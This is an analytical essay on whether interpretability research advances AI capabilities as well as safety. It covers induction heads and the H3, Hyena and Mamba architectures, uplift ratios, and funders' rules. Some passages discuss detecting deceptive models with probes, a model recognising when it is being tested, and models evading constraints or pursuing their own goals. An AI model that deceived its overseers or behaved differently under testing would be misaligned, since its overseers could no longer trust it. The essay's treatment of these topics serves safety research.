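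Later evidence is mixed on how much in-context learning depends on induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing these heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance accuracy on an artificial prediction task. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without them but still beat chance. Other experiments suggest that a different kind of head, which carries a summary of the task, matters more for in-context learning. In 2026, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues were still asking in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* whether induction circuits underlie all in-context learning.

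The H3 designers' test was useful as long as language models have to copy things from earlier in a text, whether or not this copying explains most in-context learning.

### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

A state space model reads a text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. If the memory is a single number h, and x is the current input, the update is

hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b·xₜ

where a determines how much of the old memory survives and b how much of the new input enters. H3 combines two such memories by multiplication:

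output = Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, as in attention. Suppose the text contains "a 3" and later another "a", after which the model should output 3. When the model reads the 3, its short memory holds the preceding "a", and the first multiplication passes the 3 into the long memory. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves the 3.

H3's short memory does the same job as the earlier of the two attention heads, which is probably not a coincidence. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues sketch how attention solves the task, following the account by Olsson and colleagues. The first attention layer in their sketch shifts the text by one token, as the short memory does.

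The largest hybrid of H3 and attention in the study had 2.7 billion parameters. Its perplexity on the Pile, a big collection of text, was 5.4, compared with 5.7 for a Transformer of the same size.

Two months after H3, a group that included some of the same researchers generalized its design in *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023). Their design alternates multiplication with a step that mixes information across the whole text, and it allows any number of rounds, where H3 corresponds to two. They compared designs using small tests of recall, counting and arithmetic, which they described as grounded in interpretability research. The designs that did best on these tests also did best on ordinary text. This is good evidence that the tests were useful, because they take far less compute than training a language model.

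With 355 million parameters, Hyena needed 3.93 × 10¹⁹ training operations to match the perplexity of a GPT-style Transformer trained with 4.77 × 10¹⁹. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2, or one month of progress if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Despite needing fewer operations, Hyena ran slower than a highly optimized version of attention on texts of about 2,000 tokens, the length used in training. It became faster somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and was 100 times faster at 64,000.

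### What became of these designs

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post about the H3 and Hyena papers, said their type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. Its author expected the papers to have little effect on when powerful AI arrives, but took them as a warning about publishing interpretability research. One commenter was less worried and knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had persisted as models grew.

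By the end of the year, H3 and Hyena looked weaker than their designers had reported. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models under the same conditions, using a stronger Transformer for comparison. At about 360 million parameters, the Transformer's perplexity was 9.44, compared with 10.07 for Hyena and 10.38 for H3. On average, 82% of the gap between the Transformers and the other models came from 6.4% of the tokens, those that complete a pair of tokens seen earlier in the text. For example, if "Tim Rice" has already appeared once, a model should predict "Rice" after the next "Tim". A Transformer with 70 million parameters predicted such tokens better than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

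H3's designers had set out to provide this skill, and H3 had scored almost 100% on their tests of it. Each test required the model to recall only one item per text, always at the end, from a vocabulary of at most a few dozen symbols. Real text requires many such recalls, over varying distances and from a huge vocabulary. Interpretability research had correctly identified the weakness, but the tests based on it were too easy to show whether anyone had fixed it. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder test and found that adding a little attention, only where the text repeats itself, closed 97.4% of the gap.

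In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) found another solution. In earlier state space models, a and b are the same for every token. If a is 0.9, only about 0.5% of a stored item is left after 50 tokens, however important it was. Mamba calculates these values from the current token, so it can keep its memory almost unchanged while reading irrelevant tokens. Dao had also worked on H3, and Mamba's basic block is a simplified version of H3's. The 3-billion-parameter Mamba matched Transformers twice its size, and Mamba models generated text five times faster than Transformers of similar size.

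*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, describes H3 as the last and most successful attempt to make memory depend on content while keeping the update rule fixed. Mamba's approach replaced it. Developers have since released many models based on Mamba. *Mambalaya* (2026) cites Codestral Mamba and Falcon Mamba, as well as Jamba and Nemotron-H, which combine Mamba with attention. According to *2Mamba2Furious* (2026), a later version of Mamba became one of the two components of Gated DeltaNet. *HydraHead* (2026) cites further successors, including Mamba-3.

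The post's prediction was therefore right about H3 and Hyena themselves, but the commenter's observation now looks less accurate. Designs derived from these two have been used in much larger models, often alongside some attention. The leading companies keep the designs of their strongest models secret, so outsiders don't know how much those models use such layers.

### How much credit the induction-head study deserves

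H3's designers took one of their two tests from the induction-head study and confirmed to safety researchers that the study was a core motivation. According to the 2023 case study, Hyena's designers wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without research on the mechanisms of Transformers, and named the induction-head study among others. But researchers are often generous in their acknowledgments, and a citation does not show what they would have done without the work they cite.

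Fu and colleagues' own results help with that question. The older design in this comparison is Gated State Spaces, which other researchers had already developed for language. The figures are perplexities for models with about 125 million parameters. An ordinary Transformer scored 20.6.

| | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

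Without attention, H3 was a big improvement over the older design. With two attention layers, it was only 0.2 points better than the older design, which already beat the Transformer by 0.8 points. So most of the hybrid's advantage over the Transformer did not depend on H3, and even less of it depended on induction heads. Much of the hybrid's speed did not depend on them either, because it comes from the fixed-size memory that all state space models have.

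The designers could probably have found the weakness another way. Their second test, associative recall, goes back to at least 2016, though the version in their paper exposed the weakness only mildly. In *H3* (2023), a blog post, Fu, Dao and colleagues reported that with strings of 40 tokens and a vocabulary of 20, the two older designs scored only 20.1% and 27.1%, while H3 scored 99.1%. Slightly harder versions of an old test would therefore have exposed the problem just as clearly. But someone had to think of trying them, and the induction-head study gave a reason to believe that this kind of recall matters for language.

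The case for crediting interpretability is weaker for Mamba. One of Gu and Dao's two main examples was the induction-head task, but the other adapts a different older task, requiring a model to copy some tokens and ignore the rest. They call the idea of letting memory depend on the input "quite natural" and note that others had tried special cases of it. The main obstacle was that it made training slow, and they overcame this with little help from interpretability, by designing an algorithm around the memory of graphics chips.

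When credit is assigned by comparing the world with and without a finding, the shares may also not add up to 100%. Suppose H3 required state space models, multiplication as in an earlier variant of attention, a fast algorithm and a test that exposed the problem. H3 would not exist if any of the four were missing, so each gets credit for the whole gain, and the total is 400%. Now suppose two tests were available and either would have been enough. Removing one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit, although H3 needed at least one.

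The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging the difference each contribution makes over every order in which the contributions could have arrived. If the induction-head task is the only test, it and the other three contributions get 25% each. If there is a second, interchangeable test, the two tests get 5% each and the other three contributions get 30% each.

Shares of this kind are suitable for scoring a whole field because they add up to 100%. The simple comparison is better for deciding whether to publish a finding, because that decision depends on how much sooner the finding will lead other people to build something. For H3, the difference may be a few months or nothing.

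### What safety gained from induction heads

Olsson and colleagues gave two reasons their study should help with safety. First, induction heads appear suddenly during training, and dangerous behavior might do the same, so it is useful to examine one sudden change closely. Second, in-context learning makes a model's behavior after a long prompt harder to predict. In the worst case, a model might start pursuing its own goal while processing a prompt, without any change to its weights, and people would want to know which mechanism allowed this.

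Both reasons are sensible, but they describe possible benefits, and it is much harder to find a safety tool that was influenced by induction heads as much as H3 was. Two examples raised in the discussion of the 2023 case study came from other research. One participant could name only one new alignment method that had come out of interpretability, a form of steering that came from research on models' values. Another participant pointed out that the study of a network trained on the board game Othello had inspired a similar method.

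The study may have helped safety researchers in less visible ways, by giving them a well-understood mechanism to practice on and showing that parts of a language model can be understood. But using its findings to improve capability could also hurt safety work, because if developers replace most of a model's attention with something else, some of what researchers have learned about attention heads will no longer apply.

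So neither side of the uplift ratio is well measured. H3 is a real capability gain, but its designers might have achieved most of it without the study. The safety gain could be larger than the capability gain or close to zero. Critics who cite H3 as proof of a large externality and defenders who cite the study as a safety advance both claim more than the evidence supports.

### Attention sinks and outlier values

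Attention gives every earlier token a score, s, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

shareᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

An attention head must distribute 100% of its attention even when no token is relevant. If it has 1,000 tokens to choose from and their scores are equal, each gets 0.1% and the head adds a blend of the whole text to its output. If the first token scores 9 points more than the others, it gets 89% of the attention. The head is then nearly switched off, as long as that token contributes almost nothing to the output. Language models learn to do this, which is why attention sinks form.

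The discovery was immediately useful for processing long texts. A Transformer stores intermediate results for every token it reads, so a long conversation takes more and more memory. Deleting the oldest results saves memory, but in 2023, researchers working on long streams of text found that the output deteriorated badly as soon as the first few tokens were gone, because the heads had lost their sinks. Keeping the results for those few tokens along with the most recent ones prevented this. The model can then run for longer, but it can't draw on more text at once, because the results in between are still deleted.

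This use is due almost entirely to the finding, since the remedy follows directly from it. But the researchers set out to make models cheaper to run. Their result is a capability gain, and it is also an externality only if we count their work as part of a field that aims at safety.

The gate that Qiu and colleagues added in 2025 addresses the cause of attention sinks. It multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, so the head can switch itself off without a sink. Adding a constant to the denominator of the formula for attention shares would have a similar effect, because the shares could then add up to less than 1. The theory of sinks explains well why such changes help, even if Qiu and colleagues could have found the gate without it.

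The main safety benefit is probably that interpretability researchers make fewer mistakes. Someone who traces where a model's attention goes might otherwise conclude that the first word of a prompt strongly influences the answer.

Potts also mentions outlier values, which are activations far larger than the rest. They matter when engineers compress a model by storing its numbers in 8 bits, which allow only 256 levels. If the levels are spread from −60 to 60, they are about 0.47 apart, and a value of 0.2 is rounded to zero. If engineers store the few outliers separately, and the other values lie between −3 and 3, the levels are only about 0.02 apart. Knowing about the outliers therefore lets engineers compress a model with much less damage. This is clearly an efficiency gain, with no obvious safety gain beyond making models cheaper for everyone, including safety researchers.

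### What counts as interpretability

Potts accepts that much of the work on attention sinks and outlier values was informal and relied partly on intuition and trial and error, but he still considers it interpretability. He also includes the research that gave Transformers better ways to represent the position of each word, which helped make very long prompts possible. If this work counts as interpretability, then interpretability has contributed to many of the advances behind current models. The 2022 scoring by Hendrycks and his co-author left out broad studies of how models behave, such as scaling laws, and found that interpretability had almost no effect on capability.

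Each definition is reasonable, but the choice between them can reverse how we judge the field. Suppose formal work on the mechanisms inside networks has produced four units of safety and one of capability, and informal analysis has added one unit of safety and five of capability.

| | ΔS | ΔC | Uplift ratio | Net value at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal work only | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Formal and informal work | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | −7 |

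Under the broader definition, the same research counts as contributing six times as much to capability. Potts would welcome that result because he is answering skeptics who doubt that interpretability improves models, but someone following the minimal-externality rule would count it as a much larger externality.

Changing the definition of interpretability partway through a comparison also gives a misleading ratio. Potts counts free-form analysis as interpretability when it improves attention, but he did not credit interpretability when free-form analysis found why GPT-4o flattered its users. He may have a good reason, since the GPT-4o analysis seems to have examined the model's behavior and training rather than its internals. But if informal work counts only when it raises capability, the field will look worse for safety than it is. The opposite error is to credit interpretability with every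 safety result that involved studying a model, but dismiss H3 as the work of outsiders.

A funder considering a single project can avoid most of this problem, because a study of attention sinks has the same effects whether or not people call it interpretability. The definition matters only when someone adds up the effects of many projects to judge the field as a whole.

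## Whether safety value and capability value rise together

The minimal-externality rule and the uplift ratio help people choose between projects only if some projects add less capability than others for each unit of safety. Some interpretability researchers doubt that the differences are large. They expect any insight that would help people align a powerful AI (make it pursue the goals its developers intend) to be about as useful for building a more powerful one. Their argument has three premises:

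1. The understanding people need to align a model is also what they need to improve it.
2. The two benefits therefore grow roughly in proportion.
3. Some insights may help one side more than the other, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

If all three are true, sorting projects by their ratios is of little use. The fact that interpretability has rarely improved models would also be no reason for comfort, because it would mean only that interpretability's tools are still weak.

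### The case for proportionality

Lucius Bushnaq, who was working on interpretability at the safety organization Apollo Research, has a demanding standard for understanding a language model. In *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability* (Segerie and Bushnaq, 2023), the transcript of a public debate, he said that people who really knew a model's algorithms could write a decent language model directly in Python, without training one. Earlier that year, he had suggested that detecting deception and aligning AI properly probably require enough understanding to hand-write a program about as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

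Bushnaq thinks interpretability is feasible because models work well on text that wasn't in their training data. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, fitted to GPT-3's training text, would do very badly on new text because it would be little more than a lookup table. GPT-3 has as many weights but does well on new text, so Bushnaq infers that training found something much simpler than its number of weights suggests. His opponent, the safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, called this one of the best arguments he had heard for the feasibility of interpretability, but added that people may be unable to understand even a short description.

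Anyone who could write such a program would probably also see how to improve it. Bushnaq thinks this level of insight carries a high risk of massive capability gains, since people found current architectures mostly by guesswork, and these are unlikely to be near the limit of what the available hardware and data allow. He compares it to quantum mechanics, which made both lasers and atomic bombs possible. He accepts the risk because he sees no shortcut to alignment. Engineers can build a billion-dollar machine that works on the first try because they have a solid theory of it, and he thinks AI will need such a theory too.

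Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who described the three routes from interpretability to capability, thought it likely that interpretability's potential effect on capabilities is proportional to its usefulness for alignment, because better tools yield better insights for both. A commenter in the discussion that followed went further, describing the theory of neural networks as a single tree of discoveries with no separate branch for alignment. The commenter allowed that some insights might help one side a bit more, but expected people to learn which ones only years after publication.

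Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, took a milder view at the time. He thought interpretability had done little for either safety or capabilities because researchers were not yet good at it. If it succeeded, he expected its safety and capability benefits to be strongly correlated, but still expected the field to be far better on balance than most capability work. He thought the interesting question was how many research directions advance capabilities much more than alignment.

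### What a constant ratio would imply

If every project has the same ratio k, then ΔS = kΔC, and the formula for net value becomes

N = ΔS − λΔC = (k − λ)ΔC

where λ is the exchange rate between safety and capability. These are the results for three projects of different sizes when k is 5:

| Project | ΔC | ΔS | N at λ = 2 | N at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Medium | 1 | 5 | 3 | −5 |
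| Large | 10 | 50 | 30 | −50 |

If every project yields five units of safety for each unit of capability, a funder gets the same ratio from any mix of projects, so the kind of project doesn't matter. The whole field does good if k, the safety gained per unit of capability, is greater than λ, the safety needed to offset that unit, and does harm if k is smaller. Projects differ only in size, so the biggest discoveries do the most good in the first case and the most harm in the second.

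The minimal-externality rule would also work badly, because it favors the small project, which contributes the least to safety. A researcher who insisted on no capability gain would have to choose work that achieves nothing.

Nanda's comparison with capability work doesn't show whether k is high enough. Suppose ordinary capability research has a ratio of 0.1 and interpretability has a ratio of 1. If λ is 2, both do net harm, even though interpretability's ratio is ten times higher. The comparison is more useful for persuading a capability researcher to change fields, because that researcher would otherwise be doing work with a ratio of 0.1.

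His word "correlated" also leaves more room for choice than "proportional" does. Suppose one standard deviation in capability gains across projects is a factor of 10, and the ratio of safety gains to capability gains varies independently, with a standard deviation of a factor of about 3. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between safety gains and capability gains is then 1/√(1 + 0.5²), or 89%. Yet a project one standard deviation above the average ratio provides ten times as much safety per unit of capability as a project one standard deviation below it. If the average ratio is 5, these two projects have ratios of about 16 and 1.6, so at an exchange rate of 5, the first is clearly worth doing and the second is clearly harmful.

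### Whether alignment needs the same understanding

Some interpretability enthusiasts accept the first premise. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah, a pioneer of the field, hoped that better tools would let engineers design models deliberately instead of by trial and error. Engineers would know why a model works and how to improve it, and the same knowledge would help them foresee its failures. Goodfire compares interpretability to the microscope, which is useful for diagnosis but mattered more for deepening our understanding of biology. The company expects similarly broad benefits for AI, including better alignment, training and efficiency.

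But some safety work requires only detection. A developer who finds out that a model is lying can decide not to release it, even without knowing how to build a better one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review that both Bushnaq and Nanda signed, treats monitoring and auditing as a separate use from improving training and inference. Separate uses could still depend on the same knowledge. The cyberattack probes in Gemini are better evidence, because their designers did not have to work out how Gemini writes code.

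Bushnaq does not trust this kind of deception detection once models are much smarter than people. Detectors rely on signs that happen to accompany deception, and no theory predicts when those signs will stop appearing. He also doubts that models have a separate component for lying. A model may lie using the same social skills it uses for everything else, which would leave nothing specific to detect.

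The evidence on lie detectors partly supports Bushnaq. Probes that caught lies models were instructed to tell did much worse on lies models had learned to tell in training, but Hollinsworth and colleagues later got better results without any deeper theory of lying. The models in these tests are less capable than the ones Bushnaq worries about, so the results cannot show which approach will work on more capable models.

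Nanda has since moved away from the goal of complete understanding. In a 2025 interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Robert Wiblin summarized the new hope for interpretability as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team now chooses tasks that relate to specific safety goals and that it can test on existing models. He drew on Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

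If that result is typical, much of the safety benefit comes from shallow understanding, long before anyone could write a language model by hand. The first premise would then hold only for dangers that shallow methods miss. Bushnaq thinks those dangers matter most, so he could accept all of Nanda's results and still keep the premise.

### Whether measurement can separate the two

Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to measure a method's effects on both safety and capability also answers the second premise. A commenter gave this answer on *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), a post by Soares, after another reader argued that good interpretability tools are also debugging tools and therefore speed up capability research. The commenter conceded that safety and capability are hard to separate by conceptual analysis, but thought measurement could separate them. The commenter also asked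 for one major advance that transparency research had decisively influenced. The answer was Hyena, which interpretability research did influence, though the extent is hard to measure.

Measurements of direct effects contradict the second premise. Steering models toward the assistant character made them safer without lowering their benchmark scores, while steering them toward reasoning steps improved their performance in mathematics and had no measured safety benefit. Projects that use the same technique can therefore have very different ratios of safety value to capability value.

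Bushnaq, Hobbhahn and Chan are more worried about indirect effects, which these measurements miss. A benchmark won't show that an engineer got an idea from a paper two years later. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) makes a similar criticism of measuring alignment and capabilities "locally". It describes research as a tree of technologies, in which each one makes others easier to reach. Some of the final technologies are safe superintelligences and others are unsafe ones, and a discovery is good if it makes people more likely to reach a safe one first. Whether it does depends on what other researchers are doing, so the same discovery could be good in one year and bad in another.

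The post also describes two ways alignment research can help capabilities. Training on human ratings gets a model to do what people want, which is useful both to companies and for alignment. Both benefits depend on how well the training works, so they could plausibly be proportional. In some plans, robustness, the ability to cope with unusual inputs, is only a step toward alignment, and other people can use it to make models work in new settings while ignoring the rest of the plan. Interpretability is mostly a step like this. How much it helps capabilities depends on whether anyone else has a use for it, and there is no obvious reason for that to be proportional to its safety benefit.

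The ratio could also get worse as understanding deepens. Segerie asked Bushnaq to imagine GPT-4 as an ordinary computer program with a note explaining every function, and thought such a program would be much more useful for capabilities than for safety. Engineers could optimize each part, but knowing what a part does wouldn't tell them whether it is dangerous, since a function that recognizes guns is useful for both attack and self-defense. A more hopeful reader of another post by Soares expected advances that come from interpretability to be easier to interpret. That may be true of the parts, but someone could build a powerful AI from well-understood parts and still not understand the whole.

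In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares guessed that a field successful enough to matter would find large capability improvements before it made AI safe. Suppose understanding runs from 0 to 10, large capability gains begin at 4, and alignment becomes possible at 8. Every step between 4 and 8 then adds capability without making AI safe. The benefits of reaching 8 might outweigh the harm done along the way, but a field that stopped at 7 would have done mostly harm. Soares still supports interpretability research, but wants researchers to keep insights that improve capability private once they begin to appear.

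Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, also expect the balance to vary between projects and over time. They cite DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which reported a new pattern in how a model's size should grow with computing power and led directly to a model that beat its competitors. It is hard to name a safety gain of similar size from the same finding, although research on scaling laws counts as interpretability only under a broad definition. One commenter on Soares's post argued that the balance could change because most advances have come from trying many designs, which gets more expensive as models grow. Capability researchers may then turn to interpretability for ideas they would once have found by trial and error.

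### Whether anyone can spot the exceptions

Even if the ratio of safety value to capability value varies across research, researchers cannot use the differences unless they can predict them. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories.

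Hobbhahn and Chan do not go that far. They ranked basic insights as riskier than detection methods, which makes sense only if people can predict some of the difference in risk. They also considered superposition, in which networks store more concepts than they have neurons by using each neuron for several. They thought a sparse coding scheme for separating the concepts would be less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into Transformers that did the same. Sparse autoencoders are such a scheme, and so far they have had little direct effect on capability. This is only one prediction, and nobody has found the fundamental insight to compare sparse autoencoders with.

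Even fairly weak predictions can be useful. According to *Dual-useness is a ratio*, researchers who have many ideas and are willing to drop them should end up with much better ratios than researchers devoted to one big idea. Suppose someone has ten ideas whose ratios vary by a factor of about 3, as in the earlier example, and picks the one that looks best. If they can predict the ratios perfectly, the chosen idea will typically have about six times the average ratio. If their guesses have a correlation of only 0.3 with the true ratios, it will still have about 1.7 times the average. The third premise makes ratios useless for choosing projects only if the correlation is close to zero.

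Optimism is a separate problem because someone who overestimates all ten ratios by the same factor will still rank them correctly, but may pursue the best idea even when all ten are harmful. The same post predicts that many people who join AI companies to work on alignment will look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to defend to their acquaintances.

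### Rare large findings

Most discoveries do not greatly advance either safety or capability, but a few have enormous effects. Hobbhahn and Chan give the original Transformer paper as an example. They suggest that a breakthrough on superposition could greatly improve understanding of language models and also lead to designs that need a tenth of the computing power. Someone who has published five minor results without causing harm should not conclude that a major result will be harmless too.

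Suppose 99 minor papers each add 1 unit of safety and 0.1 of capability, and one major paper adds 100 units of safety and 200 of capability.

| | ΔS | ΔC | Ratio | N at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 minor papers | 99 | 9.9 | 10 | 79 |
| One major paper | 100 | 200 | 0.5 | −300 |
| All 100 papers | 199 | 209.9 | 0.95 | −221 |

The 100 separate ratios of safety effect to capability effect average 9.9, which looks excellent, but the field as a whole has done harm. A good record so far doesn't rule out a harmful major paper later, because if each paper has a 1% chance of being a major one, there is a 37% chance that 100 papers will include none. A major paper could just as easily have a large safety effect and a small capability effect, in which case the minor papers would make the field look worse than it is.

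This is a good reason to distrust average ratios, but it fits poorly with the second premise. If the ratio were constant, the major paper would also have a ratio of 10, and we could reliably infer that from minor papers, provided that anyone could measure their tiny effects. Rare large findings change how we should judge the field only if their ratios differ from those of ordinary papers. People who use both arguments therefore have to choose between saying that every discovery has the same ratio of benefit to harm and saying that the next big one might be much worse than we would expect from past ones.

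### Data that would distinguish a constant ratio from a varying one

To test proportionality, researchers would need estimates of ΔS and ΔC for a large number of projects, including effects that appeared years later. If the ratio is constant, then

log ΔS = log k + log ΔC

and on a graph with logarithmic scales, the projects should lie close to a straight line with a slope of 1. A slope below 1 would mean that bigger capability gains come with worse ratios, as Segerie's example of the annotated program suggests. A graph like this leaves out projects whose capability effect is zero or negative, so researchers would have to examine those separately. They are the most informative cases, because a project with a clear safety benefit and no capability effect after many years is inconsistent with any constant ratio.

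Some of the scatter around the line would come from errors in the estimates. Having two teams assess the same projects independently would show how much. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the estimated ratios of safety value to capability value have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the disagreements between teams imply that errors alone would produce 0.4. If the errors are independent of the true ratios, the true standard deviation is √(0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.3, which is a factor of 2. The teams would have to estimate safety and capability separately, because someone who thinks a paper is important may score it high on both and create a false correlation.

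The existing record provides a rougher test. If interpretability has helped capabilities so little because its tools are weak, it should have helped safety equally little. Potts's failure to name a clear safety success fits this prediction. The Gemini probes may be an exception, since they are useful for safety but offer no obvious lesson about how to build a stronger model. One such case does not refute the claim that safety value and capability value are roughly proportional, especially since that claim is supposed to apply to deep insights.

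Testing the third premise takes longer. Researchers would have to record forecasts of a project's effects on safety and capability before publishing it, and other people would have to assess the project five or ten years later. Poor forecasts would support the third premise even if the ratios varied a great deal. Major findings are so rare, though, that even a large collection of forecasts might include only one or two of them.

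## How funders, authors and governments use these criteria

Research funders have to choose projects years before they can know the effects on safety and capability. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a $20 million program on the safety of systems that contain machine learning, in partnership with the philanthropic organizations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a forum post announcing the program, described research with high capability externalities as "explicitly out of scope".

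NSF's official call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), has a narrower rule. NSF excluded proposals that raise safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on standard performance measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. The rule restricts how a project achieves its safety gain but doesn't limit how much capability the project adds.

Models A to D show the difference. The table is based on the assumptions that safety normally rises one point for each point of capability and that "primarily" means more than half. Model E is an additional invented case.

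| Change from model A | ΔS | ΔC | Share of safety gain due to capability | NSF's rule | Minimal-externality rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To model B | 10 | 0 | 0% | Passes | Passes |
| To model C | 10 | 10 | 100% | Fails | Fails |
| To model D | 15 | 2 | 13% | Passes | Fails |
| To model E | 30 | 14 | 47% | Passes | Fails |

NSF could still fund E, even though it adds more capability than C. NSF's rule resembles the test of height above the default trend and doesn't use the exchange rate between safety and capability.

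A commenter on the announcement made the same objection, citing work that improves a model's situational awareness (its knowledge of its own circumstances) and an insight into how models work that is more useful for capabilities than for safety. The induction-head study would also have passed this rule, because its hoped-for safety benefits did not depend on H3 or any other gain in performance.

NSF welcomed interpretability research. It wrote in the call that safety may require new ways to reverse-engineer and interpret a model's internal logic, to find behavior that black-box testing would miss. In the same sentence, it invited "methods for improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic". Anyone applying the minimal-externality rule would have examined such proposals closely.

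Reviewers scored proposals on intellectual merit, benefits to society and four criteria specific to the program, including a plan to validate the claimed safety. None of the criteria required applicants to measure effects on general capabilities. NSF's standard list of benefits to society includes greater US economic competitiveness, so a capability gain could have counted in a proposal's favor.

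### Calls for proposals in 2025 and 2026

Two years later, the *Request for Proposals* (2025) from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for 21 areas of technical safety research. Its summary of those areas sets no limit on capability gains. The nearest parallel to NSF's rule is in the accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025). For research on inputs that make models misbehave, the funder wanted cases in which a model competently pursues a harmful goal, not cases in which it merely makes mistakes, because it expected such mistakes to disappear as developers build more capable models.

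According to the guide, new tests of misbehavior would ideally also measure whether general capabilities get worse. Checking for losses makes sense for a funder that wants companies to adopt safety methods, and the same benchmarks would also show any gain. But an applicant asked only about losses has no particular reason to point out a gain.

Open Philanthropy ranked interpretability topics partly by practical usefulness. It especially wanted to fund applications of methods that use a model's internals, because such methods had rarely beaten black-box ones. Its examples of useful tasks included removing dangerous knowledge, which should lower capability, and capability elicitation, or getting a model to show all it can do. It set a high bar for more transparent architectures but did not require them to compete with mainstream models.

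Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, issued a call for proposals in 2026 on interpretability alone. *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* offers $300,000 to $1 million per project for detecting and reducing deceptive behavior in language models. It excludes work on improving the accuracy of a model's reasoning, distilling knowledge from models or eliciting capabilities, unless applicants also evaluate how that work affects monitoring, steering or assessing deceptive behavior.

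This is the closest any of these calls comes to a capability rule specific to interpretability, but it was probably not meant to limit capability. The same list excludes adversarial robustness and general-purpose auditing, which are safety topics, so the list looks like an attempt to keep a small program focused. A team with a steering method that improves reasoning could qualify by adding a test of the method's effect on deception. The call also invites research on whether detection and steering can "unlock use cases of AI", and work that unlocks them has capability externalities in the broad sense that Christiano complained about.

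Schmidt Sciences is stricter about safety uplift and wants interpretability tools that outperform black-box methods, which have no access to the model's weights. A proposal based on *AuditBench*, where the best tool was a black-box one, would have had trouble meeting this standard. NSF's call did not require this comparison, although NSF also valued interpretability for finding what black-box tests miss.

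Two broader calls have no criterion for capability effects. Schmidt Sciences (2026) asks applicants to its program on trustworthy AI for a plausible argument that their work will reduce risks from the most advanced systems. The program's research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (Schmidt Sciences, 2026), includes the relation between safety and capability as a research topic. One of its questions is whether a model with a richer understanding of the world becomes more robust or mainly gets better at evading constraints.

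The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the other call with partners including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the £15 million fund judged initial applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team. Under practical usefulness, applicants were to consider the needs of industry and regulators. The project also offered venture capital for commercial alignment products. Safety methods that companies want to buy are more likely to be used than adversarial training was, but they are also more likely to improve the product in other ways.

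### Matching the audience to the risk

A researcher who has finished a project still has to decide who should see it. In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan proposed matching the size of the audience to the work's potential for advancing capabilities. They described four levels:

1. A private document, shared with a small circle of people whom the researcher trusts to keep it confidential.
2. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment.
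3. A paper on a public preprint server, which is the least that academics usually count as research.
4. A paper at a major conference, with the widest and most mixed readership.

Publishing widely lets more people build on the work, including newcomers without connections. It also brings criticism and helps researchers' careers. But Hobbhahn and Chan thought most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics. As the audience grows, each expansion therefore adds less to safety, while the share of readers who mainly want stronger models rises.

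In this example, which uses invented numbers, the risky finding and the safer one would help safety equally, but the safer one would have a tenth of the risky one's effect on capability.

| Audience | ΔS | ΔC, risky finding | N at λ = 2, risky finding | N at λ = 2, safer finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private circle | 6 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 5.98 |
| Forum | 8 | 0.5 | 7 | 7.9 |
| Preprint server | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8.6 |
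| Conference | 10 | 3 | 4 | 9.4 |

The forum is the best place for the risky finding, and the conference is best for the safer one. The uplift ratio could mislead a researcher about the risky finding. Putting it on the preprint server has a ratio of 9/2, or 4.5, well above the exchange rate of 2. But moving it from the forum to the preprint server adds only 1 unit of safety for 1.5 units of capability. A researcher should judge each larger audience by the safety and capability it adds.

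It is hard to control who reads published research. Nanda's work on how small networks learn arithmetic reached many academics after a social media thread about it went viral. Hobbhahn and Chan advise caution at first because publication is practically impossible to reverse, while a researcher can always widen the audience later.

They also give a reason for secrecy unrelated to capability, which is that developers may train models against any published test for deception. A lie detector could therefore pass the minimal-externality rule and still be worth keeping secret.

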